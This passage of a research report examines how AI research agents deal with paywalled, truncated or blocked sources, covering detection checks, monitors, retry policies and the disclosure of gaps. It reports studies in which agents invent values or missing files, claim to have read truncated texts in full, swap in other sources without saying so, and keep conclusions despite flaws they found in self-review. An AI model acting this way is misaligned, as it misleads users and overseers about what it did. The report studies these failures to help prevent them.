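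Adding an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced false answers only from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. They fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, but did not fall with partial data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole one does not detect that anything is missing.

Agents were somewhat less likely to give false answers when they reasoned in writing before acting. When the researchers prevented this reasoning, the rate of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data.

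Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor. After an error appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched the run and could send the agent corrections. Before the agent submitted its answer, code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool output and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. A language model then checked only whether the answer addressed the original question. If an answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

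With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. It was good at catching figures that appeared nowhere in the data, but much less effective with partial data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted because no error occurred to trigger it. Recalculation did not help either, since the sum of half a table matches the half that the agent received. Similarly, a sentence about Velan that the agent took from an abstract would match the abstract.

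An earlier version of the monitor took the obvious approach of asking a language model whether the answer was fabricated. This worked poorly, since 46 of its 118 rejections were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

### How often agents notice

Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers, so they could not always tell an agent that missed a problem from one that saw it and carried on. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, directly measured whether agents noticed faults. Six models ran 1,920 trials on 24 simulated tasks, including file management, share trading and travel booking. Each trial had either no fault or one fault that occurred once. Three types of fault were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet type was a call that succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent or a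 list with one item missing.

Another model read what the agent wrote after the call and judged, without being told whether there had been a fault, whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud failures and 58.8% of the quiet ones. The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of one another, although the faults required quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message rather than to the content.

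The 58.8% is an overestimate of how often the agents recognised quiet failures, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked properly. If they raise false alarms at the same rate after a quiet failure, they recognised only about 44% of them ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8)). The same correction gives about 88% for loud failures.

Kraishan also tried telling agents to check, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection of quiet failures went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 received this instruction, so a different wording or model might do better.

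The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning. In Kraishan's trials, the rate at which reasoning models mentioned faults was 9.3 percentage points lower than for ordinary models from the same families, whereas Kaynar and colleagues found that reasoning reduced false answers. But Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared different models and counted only the faults they mentioned in writing, so the reasoning models may have detected faults that weren't counted. Neither result is a good basis for choosing a model.

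Kraishan found that quiet faults hardly changed the final state of the simulated systems, partly because agents often only read the wrong value and did not act on it. This reassuring finding does not carry over to research agents, because their whole output is an account of what they read.

### From truncated tables to paywalled articles

Neither study used paywalled articles, so applying the results to a paywall preview is an inference. Some of the models were small, and all except DeepSeek-V4 date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for research agents sold now.

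There is a fair case for treating a preview as partial data, because the two are alike in the ways that seem to matter: both arrive without an error, are genuine, and make sense by themselves. An abstract is, if anything, more convincing than half a table, because it is written to stand alone and normally ends with a conclusion.

However, unlike truncated tables, many previews carry an obvious clue that text is missing, such as a button to buy the article. A model may also detect that a clinical trial lacks a methods section, but it has no expected row count against which to check a company's sales table. And in Kaynar and colleagues' web requests, the "partial" fault altered numbers, whereas a paywall cuts text. The effect is likely to have the same direction for previews, but its size is unknown. An operator can measure it by planting blocked sources in a test run.

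### Checks that code can run on each page

An instruction to be careful did little in these tests, so it makes sense to check each page with ordinary code before the model reads it. Zhang tested several simple detectors on 99 unusable and 195 usable replies. The best single detector, which flagged any page with little visible text, caught 76% of the unusable replies and wrongly flagged 7% of the usable ones. Searching for phrases typical of bot tests and refusals caught only 6% of the unusable replies.

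A combination of three checks did better. It flagged any page that had fewer than 930 characters, came from a redirect to the site's homepage, or resembled the site's reply to a made-up address. This caught 86% of the unusable replies, or 79% without the last check, and wrongly flagged about 6%. A language model that judged the same pages caught only 57%, mainly because it accepted most of the empty frames as content. A trained text classifier caught 91% but wrongly flagged 13%.

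None of these detectors was designed for paywalls. An abstract of 250 words has about 1,600 characters, so it would pass the length test easily. A preview needs checks that compare the page with what the full source should contain:

| Check | Flags a page if | Would wrongly flag | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It has far fewer words than the source should have | Letters, editorials, corrections, short news items | A preview padded with menus, comments or related articles |
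| Sections | A research article lacks methods, results or references | Essays, case reports, many older articles | A preview that lists every heading without the text beneath |
| Subscription wording | It contains phrases such as "subscribe to continue" or "log in to read" | Open articles with a newsletter box, articles about paywalls | Unusual wording, other languages, a preview with no notice |
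| Paywall metadata | The page's code labels the article as not free | Full text that the site served anyway, for example to a subscriber | Any site that does not use the label |
| Ending | The text stops mid-sentence or at the tool's size limit | Pages that end in a list, a table or a caption | A cut that falls at the end of a paragraph |

The length check needs a decent estimate of the full text's length. For a journal article, code can multiply the number of pages in the citation by a typical word count per page. Suppose the journal had shown the abstract of the 2025 Velan trial instead of a login page. The citation gives pages 1411 to 1422, so at about 600 words a page, the full text should have around 7,000 words. If the tool returns 310 words, the agent has received about 4% of the article. Some online journals number their articles and have no page ranges, so the code has to use a cruder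 estimate, the typical length for that type of source. Even a typical length may be hard to set for news stories, because a complete story can be three paragraphs long.

A section check works best if the code counts the words under each heading, because structured abstracts often have methods and results headings too. A check that looks only for those two words would accept the abstract as the whole paper.

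The wording of a page is a less reliable sign of a paywall than it seems. *Keeping out the Masses* (2019), which trained a classifier to recognise sites with paywalls, found that paywalls behave in far more varied ways than expected, so a list of phrases to search for will need regular additions. The code will raise fewer false flags if it ignores menus and searches only the last part of the main text, where a paywall notice usually appears.

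Paywall metadata is the most direct sign when it exists. Some publishers mark subscription articles for search engines by setting a standard property, `isAccessibleForFree`, to false. The label applies to the article whether or not the agent received the full text, so it is weak evidence of an incomplete retrieval unless the text is also short. Fetch tools often discard the label when they convert a page to text, in which case the check has to run on the original page code.

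Before checking whether a page ends mid-sentence, the code should remove the site's footer, because a preview that breaks off may still be followed by a complete copyright notice. It can also compare the lengths of different pages. If several unrelated documents all come back with about 20,700 characters, the fetch tool is almost certainly cutting them off.

The size of a retrieval can help a developer recognise a failure even when the text isn't visible. Google's URL Context tool doesn't show what it retrieved, but it reports how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) the retrieval used. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Raw*, failed retrievals used about 110 to 220 tokens, compared with about 3,100 for an ordinary page.

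Every added check brings its own mistakes. If five checks each wrongly flag 5% of complete pages, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of complete pages will get at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.95⁵). An operator could flag a page on an error code alone but require two weaker signs together, such as a short text and subscription wording. Some wrong flags are tolerable because each requires only a second look, whereas if the checks miss a preview, the report may use it as if the agent had read the article.

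Checking suspect pages a second time need not be slow. Zhang simulated opening a page in a full browser only if the combined detector flagged it. This took an average of 5.8 seconds a page, compared with 20.6 seconds for opening every page in a browser, and produced as much usable text. The share of unusable pages that went unnoticed fell from 25.7% to 7.8%. A browser can load the missing content on many pages that came back as empty frames, but it won't get past a paywall.

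The checks should run while the agent is fetching, because the evidence is harder to interpret afterwards. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models logs of faulty runs, covering ten types of fault, and asked them to identify the fault in each. The best model succeeded 24.8% of the time. The researchers rate altered tool output among the hardest faults to diagnose, because the log looks normal unless it is compared with the log of a clean run.

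### Getting the model to act on a flag

Flagging a failed retrieval makes the failure visible, but the agent may still not act on it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, agents that received a warning about a suspect result became less confident, and many mentioned the warning, but they usually still gave a number. After a warning, 70.1% of answers were wrong. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%.

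*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state for them to report cut this rate roughly tenfold. The honesty prompt in Kaynar and colleagues' study was similar but made no difference with partial data, where nothing had told the agents that anything was missing. Such instructions seem to work only when agents also get a signal that something is missing.

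Zhang recommends that fetch tools return a result type with every page. For research agents, those types should include previews. In the Velan example, the tool could put "Abstract only, 310 of about 7,000 words" above the text. The agent's instructions should name "not read in full" as an acceptable result, so the agent can report the trial's status without guessing at its findings.

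## Deciding what to do about a blocked source

Once a check has flagged a source as blocked or incomplete, the agent can look for the full text elsewhere, use a weaker substitute or go without the source. The table lists these options in the order the agent should try them. The agent can skip any that clearly don't apply, such as retrying a page that requires payment.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What it costs | What can go wrong |
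|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Timeouts and rate limits often clear by themselves | Seconds or minutes | The agent keeps repeating a request that cannot succeed |
| Look for a lawful open copy, such as a preprint, a repository version or a copy on the author's own site | It is free and may be the full text | A few searches | The copy is an early version, or a different paper |
| Use a library or licensed connection | It gives the published text | Set-up, fees and a check of the licence | The agent downloads more than the licence allows |
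| Ask the user for the file | The user may have access, or know someone who does | Delay and the user's time | The run stalls, or the user sends the wrong version |
| Use the abstract or a secondary account, labelled as such | It often gives the main finding | Detail and certainty | A missing detail would have changed the conclusion |
| Leave the source unread and record it | The run can continue | A known gap | The source was key |
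| Stop and report that the question cannot be answered | It avoids an unsupported conclusion | The user gets no answer, or only part of one | Another source would have settled the question |

### Getting the full text

Retrying makes sense when a fault may be temporary, such as a timeout or a 429 (too many requests). *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trained an agent to recover from tool faults, describes a run in which a request for a user's details returned a 429. The agent repeated the request and got the details. A 401 or 402 won't clear until someone logs in or pays, so the agent should look for another copy right away.

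Repeatedly retrying a blocked source can end in a misleading report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made 25 failed requests for two pages about Volkswagen's sustainability ratings. The agent then reported ratings from six agencies and cited a third address, which it had never opened, as the primary source.

Free indexes such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex can help an agent find open copies of blocked papers. *Distribird* (2026) searches both but restricts the results to open-access papers so that it can retrieve the full text. A research agent should not do this, because closed papers would never appear in its results. It is better to search everything and then use the indexes to look for an open copy of each blocked paper. If the copy is a preprint, the report should cite the preprint, since the figures may have changed before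 publication.

The agent may also fetch the wrong paper. Fischer and colleagues describe how looking up a copy by an incorrect DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) can lead the agent to another real paper, which it then reads and quotes accurately. They cite a study of 931 papers in which the DOI was the least accurate field in generated bibliographies. Their system requires the agent to quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or return "not found", but this doesn't catch the error because the sentence is real. The agent should therefore compare the fetched paper's title, authors and year with the original reference before reading it.

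Signing in through a library can help an agent find many more sources. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, researchers asked two coding agents to find 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Codex found 42 of the articles without a library login and 82 after one of the researchers signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Claude Code went from 15 to 79. Each agent ran once with the login and once without, on a single topic. The login also let the agents into sites that had blocked them as bots, so subscriptions may not account for the whole gain. For example, the American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login.

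These gains seem to conflict with the Elicit comparison, in which lack of access explained at most a third of the missed studies. But Elicit ranked papers on titles and abstracts alone, whereas 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing, so an agent often needed the full text to tell that an article was relevant. A library connection should therefore help most when the relevant detail appears only in the full text of a paper about something else, such as an infection rate in a trial of healing time. The operator should first check that the library's licence permits automated use, since many licences limit bulk downloading.

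If the agent still can't get the text, it can ask the user. One list of requests is less of a nuisance than a series of interruptions, and the agent can work on other parts of the report while it waits. In each request, the agent should explain why the source matters, for instance that the 2025 Velan trial has 4,000 patients and may report infections. The Spanish plume study gives some idea of how much supplied files can help. Five tools that had to search for articles each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 that discuss the plume at length. When the researchers gave three tools PDFs of all 102 articles, each identified all 18, but also overrated many of the articles that mention the plume only in passing.

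### Settling for less

An abstract is usually the best substitute for a paper, but *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) notes that abstracts often omit critical details beyond the main result. The abstract of the 2025 trial might report that deep infections doubled under Velan but omit that nearly all of them followed one type of surgery, which a hospital would want to know.

Secondary accounts are riskier because someone else has chosen what to pass on. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a study of academic ebook collections, reported what an abstract stated when only the abstract was available, and disclosed this. It did not use as evidence any result known only from another paper's summary. That rule may be too strict for a report on current events, where a news agency's account of a closed document can be the only one available. The report should then attribute the claim to the news agency,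 not to the document.

Agents can also replace a blocked source with much looser substitutes. For CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), two Tow Center researchers asked Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, to summarise articles from publishers that were suing OpenAI. For a PCMag article, Atlas drew on tweets about the article, syndicated versions, citations in other outlets and related coverage. For a New York Times article, it summarised reporting by The Guardian, The Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press.

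Those four outlets may be enough for a user who wants to know about the event, but they can't show what the New York Times reported. The researchers point out that Atlas had turned a request for a specific article into one for a general topic. An agent could also mistake one source for four if all four outlets had based their stories on the New York Times article.

Some research agents are designed to substitute another source for one they cannot read. The agent in *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) switches to another type of source whenever it meets an access barrier, regardless of how relevant or credible the results were. The system keeps a list of what it still needs to find, so a poor substitute leaves the question open. But it allows only three attempts at each line of inquiry, and a run can end with some questions only partly answered.

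### The argan-oil case

Fei and colleagues describe a case in which an agent disclosed its substitution and still got a poor result. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 research tasks based on published papers. The agent receives the background and the unresolved problem, but not the paper's findings, and must investigate and write a report. In this case, the agent was expected to report the global-warming potential of argan oil, in kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per litre.

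The agent, running GLM-5.2, found the paper on which the task was based. According to its log, it could not access the full text because of a paywall, and it used the paper only as evidence that such a study existed. After one unsuccessful search for the energy needed to extract argan oil mechanically, it concluded that the data were "not readily available" and stopped looking. It then borrowed a figure of 0.03–0.05 kilowatt-hours per kilogram from rapeseed and coconut, and set its own values for transport and roasting. The log contains no results from ecoinvent or Agribalyse, two standard libraries of life-cycle data.

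The agent disclosed the substitution under limitations. It scored 0.4 out of 1 for matching the paper's conclusion and 0.26 overall. Fei and colleagues attribute the low scores to the missing data.

The disclosure could not help because it left any error in the borrowed energy figure in the total. A carbon footprint is the sum of the emissions from each stage of production, and a stage's emissions are roughly the energy it uses multiplied by the emissions per unit of energy. Suppose a report puts the footprint of argan oil at 2 kg per litre, half of it from extraction, but extraction takes three times as much energy as the borrowed figure. The true footprint is then 4 kg. A reader who sees a note under limitations knows that 2 kg may be wrong but still doesn't have the right figure.

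Disclosing a substitution is enough only when the answer barely depends on the borrowed figure. If extraction caused only 2% of the emissions, for example, the same threefold error would raise the total by just 4%. An agent can test this by running the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values. If the conclusion holds for both, the agent can keep the substitute and label it. Otherwise, it should report the whole range or explain that it could not determine the footprint.

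The agent could also have looked for other studies of argan oil. Bayssi, Naimi and colleagues had published a separate analysis of its carbon impact, *Revealing the ecological footprint of Argan (Argania spinosa) derivatives* (2024). The agent may not have been able to read that paper either, but it could have asked the user for both papers.

This is a single case, although Fei and colleagues found thin searching in 54.9% of their 800 runs. It is also slightly artificial, because the blocked paper contained the answer the benchmark was testing for. But an agent working for a real user should also try hardest to get a paper that appears to answer the question.

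### Going without

Leaving a source unread is harmless when other sources can take its place. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) used an agent to collect unsolved mathematics problems from papers and web pages for *ResearchMath-14K*. The agent discarded every document behind a paywall, which made sense because they wanted many problems and no single document was essential. The hospital can't leave the 2025 trial unread, because no other source in the example reports on infections. In either case, the agent should list the unread source in its coverage record.

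If the unread source is key and nothing else can settle the question, the agent should withhold the conclusion. *AgentAbstain* (2026) defines abstention to include refusing, asking for clarification and holding back an action that the evidence does not justify. The agent can still report what it can support. It could tell the hospital that wounds healed faster under Velan in two small trials, and that it cannot recommend a switch until someone has read the 2025 trial.

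An agent can also give up too soon. In another run from *Bench2Robust*, the untrained version of the model first searched for a user by name and postcode and received a malformed reply. It immediately handed the task to a human, although it could have searched by email address.

### How long to keep trying

FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* compares an agent that gave up with one that persisted. The website SecurityWeek had written, citing CyberSeek data, that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. FutureSearch asked both agents for the original source of the claim. OpenAI's agent failed to read the interactive map on CyberSeek's site. It mentioned job-postings data from a company called Lightcast but did not investigate fully, and it named the wrong source. Perplexity's agent persisted and traced the claim to Lightcast's data.

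Persistence did not help Perplexity's agent with another question, about total excess deaths per million in the UK by the end of 2023. It ran essentially the same search six times when it needed to switch to a structured dataset, such as Our World in Data's. Two examples can't show which product is better, but they suggest limiting further attempts to cases where the agent can use a different route or the fault may have cleared since the last attempt.

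Agents often keep using a source even after recognising that it is useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a search tool that in some runs returned only irrelevant paragraphs. The agents judged 97–100% of these results useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Adding a second search tool that worked did not always help. Llama-3.1-8B had switched to it by its fourth action on only 17% of questions.

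When the researchers told the smaller models how many actions they had, the models mostly waited until their last action to answer. Doubling the limit roughly doubled their use of the broken tool but did not improve their success. A rule in the program's code worked better. It forced the agent to answer after five consecutive results that the agent itself had judged useless, and success with a broken tool rose for every model.

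A research agent needs a similar rule, but one that forces it to change route or record a gap. Forcing it to answer would be dangerous. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was made to answer from memory at that point, it was right on only 114 of 284 questions. The limit of five suited a test in which sources recovered within three failures or not at all, so an operator would have to adjust it for real websites.

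How hard an agent tries to read a blocked source should depend on whether the source could change its conclusion. To judge this, the agent can suppose that the source contains the finding most damaging to its draft. If the conclusion would still hold, one attempt is enough, plus a retry if the fault looks temporary. Otherwise, the agent should try every lawful way to get the full text, including asking the user for it. If none works, it should weaken or withhold the conclusion.

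The blocked Velan trial is far larger than the two small ones combined. A bad result there would outweigh everything the agent has read, so the agent should make the full effort to get it. A third small trial of healing time deserves one attempt. When an agent can't tell whether a source is key, it is safer to assume it is.

For routes that cost money or someone's time, a rough calculation can help:

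value of an attempt = chance of getting the source × chance that it changes the conclusion × cost of a wrong conclusion

Suppose a librarian has an 80% chance of obtaining the trial, the trial has a 10% chance of reversing the recommendation, and a mistaken switch to Velan would cost the hospital £50,000. The request is then worth up to £4,000 (0.8 × 0.1 × £50,000). The probabilities are guesses, but even if they were much too high, the request would still justify an hour of a librarian's time.

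### Ending the search on evidence

An agent also has to decide when to end the whole search, and many end it too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which, for each step of the research, an agent first writes down what it must find, then searches until it judges that it has met those criteria. For a step on Japan's elderly population, the agent had to find the number of people aged 65 and over and their share of the population in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, along with the growth rate for each decade. The figures had to come from three named organisations, and the agent had to note any disagreements between them.

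The researchers tested the system on ten reports that prepare salespeople for customer meetings, then removed the criteria and tested it again. They graded the reports against a checklist of 124 questions. In their results, "coverage" means how fully a report answers those questions, not how many relevant sources the agent read.

| Measure | With criteria | Without criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage score, from 1 to 5 | 4.31 | 4.02 |
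| Questions answered in enough detail to act on | 82.1% | 73.7% |
| Public web searches | 327 | 224 |
| Searches of internal company data | 90 | 64 |
| Time | 47 minutes | 43 minutes |

Without the criteria, the agents made about a third fewer web searches but saved only four minutes. Some of the improvement from using the criteria may come from searching more. But a version that kept the criteria and ran its steps one at a time made 368 web searches and scored only 4.10 for coverage, so more searching does not guarantee a better report.

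The experiment supports setting criteria in advance, at least for sales reports. It does not show that criteria work better than a fixed number of searches, because Choubey and colleagues removed the criteria without setting a fixed number instead.

An agent needs both a criterion for sufficient evidence and a limit on searching, because a blocked source could keep the criterion from ever being met. The agent in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) stops when it judges its evidence sufficient or after 20 rounds of searching. It reached the limit on at most 4.7% of queries in each of four benchmarks. According to the paper, the agent may judge its evidence sufficient without having found all of it.

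The wording of a criterion affects whether an agent can meet it without reading a blocked source. If the hospital's agent has to "find evidence on infections", a passing remark in one of the small trials would be enough. But if it has to "read the largest trial that reports infections" and that trial is behind a login page, it hasn't met the criterion and has to try another route or report the gap.

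## Why known gaps go unreported, and what agents are meant to disclose

When an agent fails to read a source, readers learn of it only if the agent carries that fact through the rest of the run and into the report. In the Velan example, the log of tool calls shows that the link to the 2025 trial led to a login page, but the hospital manager sees only the report. Mention of the failure can be lost at any step in between, and there is much better evidence for some of these losses than for others.

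### From the log to the reader

| Step | What could happen to the 2025 trial | Evidence for this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The agent sees the title and never opens the link | Documented |
| Taking notes | A subagent passes on its findings and leaves out the failed visit | Inferred |
| Compressing | The system shortens older messages and cuts the error | Inferred |
| Writing | The writer receives notes only on the sources that opened | Inferred from the design of such systems |
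| Self-review | The agent notes the problem and keeps its conclusion | Documented for other serious flaws |
| Revising | A rewrite deletes the sentence about the trial | Documented for other content |

The agent that encounters a login page is often not the one that writes the report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, LangChain's Open Deep Research, which has separate agents for researching, summarising, compressing the findings and writing. A summariser that has to pass on findings about wound healing, for example, has little reason to mention a page that gave it none. If it leaves the page out, the writer can't disclose the gap, because the writer has no record of it.

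Compression probably has the same effect. During a long run, the system may replace older messages with a summary to save space. An early error message is an obvious thing to cut, since it contains no facts about Velan.

There is direct evidence that research tools leave sources they found out of their reports, although it doesn't separate out the pages they failed to open. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, a small study of early-2025 products, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) asked OpenAI's and Google's tools for surveys of language research in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. Google's tool summarised heavily and often did not mention many of the sources it had picked up. *ScholarCatalyst*, which tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a later piece of research, found a similar loss. Of the relevant papers that an ordinary retrieval program ranked in its top 100, one agent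 kept 57% among its own top choices and a deep research agent kept 48%.

Two agents can get the same final score even though one never found a piece of evidence and the other found it but didn't cite it. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate cyberattacks, therefore separately counts evidence that was unavailable, evidence that an agent could have collected but didn't, and evidence that it collected but didn't cite.

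Teams of agents can also honestly report a gap that they could have filled. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a lead agent running on OpenAI's Codex that had to draft a legal document. It noticed that a commitment letter was missing and planned to make the limitation "prominent" in its memorandum. The lead could have asked for the letter, which another agent on the team had, but it contacted none of its three teammates. In 46 runs where Codex leads sent no messages, the leads never mentioned the other agents.

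A gap disclosed in the first draft may be lost in revision. Chen and colleagues asked five research agents to revise their reports. Some requests named missing content, some concerned only the format, and some asked the agent to reflect and revise. The agents carried out more than 90% of the specific requests. But averaged over the three kinds of request, each agent also damaged between 16% and 28% of what its first draft had covered, measured against a checklist for each question. This damage includes points that went from full to partial coverage. When asked to change only the format, which should leave the content as it was, the agents still damaged between 14% and 28%. Better prompts and a separate agent for revisions did not solve the problem.

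The checklists covered what a good report should contain, so the study doesn't show how often agents delete a caveat about an unread source. Such a caveat may be especially easy to lose, because a request for a shorter or clearer report gives the agent a reason to cut it. If the manager asks for a paragraph on the price of Velan, someone should check that the new version still mentions the 2025 trial.

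### Pages that agents found and never opened

Some gaps arise before an agent meets any access barrier. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested two open-weight models, Nemotron and Qwen3.5, on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned five results with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could open any of them without a paywall or login, and it had up to 20 rounds of tool calls.

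In one version of the test, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the agent's first search results. The agents still opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs:

| What happened | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search: an answer page appeared in the results | 31–42% | 44% |
| Ordinary search: the agent opened a decisive source | 8–19% | 24–32% |
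| Answer page placed first: the agent opened a decisive source | 38–46% | 36–40% |

The ranges cover runs with and without a wrong answer of the model's own earlier in the conversation.

The agents did much better when the researchers put the decisive passage directly into the conversation, so that they didn't have to open the page. Compared with ordinary search, the share of correct answers rose by 26 percentage points for Nemotron and 57 for Qwen3.5. In a separate test, increasing the number of search results from five to 20 brought up more of the answer pages, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

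These samples are small (25 questions for one model and 26 for the other), and an agent can sometimes get what it needs from a preview. But *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) found the same behaviour on a larger set. The target first appeared among the top 20 results on 336 questions, and on 184 of them (54.8%) the agent never tried to inspect it afterwards. The agents usually had the opportunity, since they took a median of 13 more actions after a target appeared.

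An unopened page leaves no error in the log, so a list of failed fetches would not include it. To find such gaps, an operator has to compare the search results with the pages the agent opened.

### Flaws that agents found and left in

Fei and colleagues examined how agents handle problems they have already identified. The argan-oil case comes from their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, which has 100 tasks in seven fields of science, drawn from 5,878 candidate papers. Seventy tasks are open-ended and 30 have a numerical target. The agent carries out every stage without human help, from planning and searching to a final review of its own report.

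Eight agents attempted every task once, which gave 800 runs with an average of 92 steps. Six of the agents used Anthropic's Claude Code software with different models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two were Codex with GPT-5-mini and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A judge agent then went through each run's log, code, data and report, and labelled the faults it found from a list of 45. These are the ones that bear most on unreported gaps:

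| Fault | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped searching too early and left important literature unexamined | 54.9% |
| Ignored contrary evidence in the conclusion after acknowledging it | 60.8% |
| Left out limitations that undermine the findings | 62.2% |
| Exaggerated the findings and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Found a severe flaw in self-review and did not fix it | 82.5% |

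Paywalls are only one reason agents search too little. The 54.9% figure covers every reason for stopping too early, and Fei and colleagues say the limits on time and tokens in all the runs may have contributed. The agents that Pagadala and colleagues tested missed decisive pages even when there was no paywall.

The most surprising case is in the last row. In that run, an agent had to test whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. The simple model did 22.4% better, but only because the neural network had barely trained. The agent recognised this and called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its review. Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken one line of code, but the agent did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4%.

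According to Fei and colleagues, this happens because a self-review is more text from the same model, and nothing in the software requires the report to change in response. They suggest that the system could refuse to accept a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. The same rule could apply to coverage. If the agent notes in its review that it never read the 2025 trial, the software could block a recommendation to switch to Velan until the agent reads the trial or weakens the recommendation.

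The percentages are probably inflated, because the judge's instructions asked for 25 to 40 separate issues per run. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the experts had found about 85% of the faults the judge reported, and the judge caught about 81% of the faults the experts found. But agreement may have been lower for some faults than for others, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group that includes thin searching and unfixed flaws. Most of the flaws concern experiments, so the 82.5% figure does not measure how often agents hide unread sources.

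In one of their cases, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that it had coded two historical texts "in full", although the log contained a notice from the fetch tool that the retrieved text was truncated. An automatic grader gave the report full marks.

### Tests with broken tools

Researchers can test disclosure more directly by making a task impossible and checking whether the agent admits it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 such tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. The instructions did not explicitly pressure the agent to hide a failure, and an agent that guessed still counted as honest if it said it had guessed. GPT-5 judged the responses.

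| What the agent faced | What it should have disclosed | Failed to disclose, average of 11 models | Failed to disclose, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | It could not open the file | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file opened but did not contain what the task needed | The information was missing | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was available | It had used a different file | 53.6% | 42.5% |
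| There was no tool for downloading a file that the next task needed | The download had failed | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | There was no such file | 60.7% | 0% |

The third row closely matches undisclosed substitution. In the last row, the agents even wrote the missing file themselves in 45% of runs on average, and gave no sign that it was synthetic.

GPT-5's results are uneven. Its system card, OpenAI's safety testing report released with the model in August 2025, describes training against deception, and Guo and colleagues think this explains the zero in the last row. OpenAI had used similar tests, with sabotaged tools and impossible instructions. The training did not carry over well to the first four rows, so a developer's good result on one kind of broken tool is weak evidence of how the model will handle another.

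All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current models may be very different. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, for instance, DeepSeek-V4 gave no false answers after being explicitly denied access.

Similar behaviour occurs in full research reports. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a study in which the phone maker Oppo's AI team analysed about 1,000 reports. When an agent could not access a database it had planned to use, it tended to fill the blank sections with invented content instead of changing its plan. Another system listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, but several of the links were dead.

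### Competing explanations

An agent may leave a gap out of its report because it never noticed the gap, had nowhere to mention it, or learned in training to produce reports that look complete. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

The best evidence that agents fail to notice gaps comes from *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. In this test, the agent had to look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned it. The tool sometimes reported an error and sometimes returned the status "ok" with unusable content. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt like those companies use in their products. A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding it.

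| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A server error or timeout | 0% |
| "ok", with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", with the wrong fields | 14.0% |
| "ok", with outdated data | 18.6% |
| "ok", with garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model reported the failure every time the tool announced it. Silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data as valid, would produce this pattern. When text was truncated, the cut always removed the one value the user wanted, so the model could easily detect the loss. This may explain why the rate for truncated text was low even though Kaynar and colleagues found that partial data causes the most false answers. A paywall preview that contains a plausible conclusion is more like the half of a sales table in Kaynar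 and colleagues' study.

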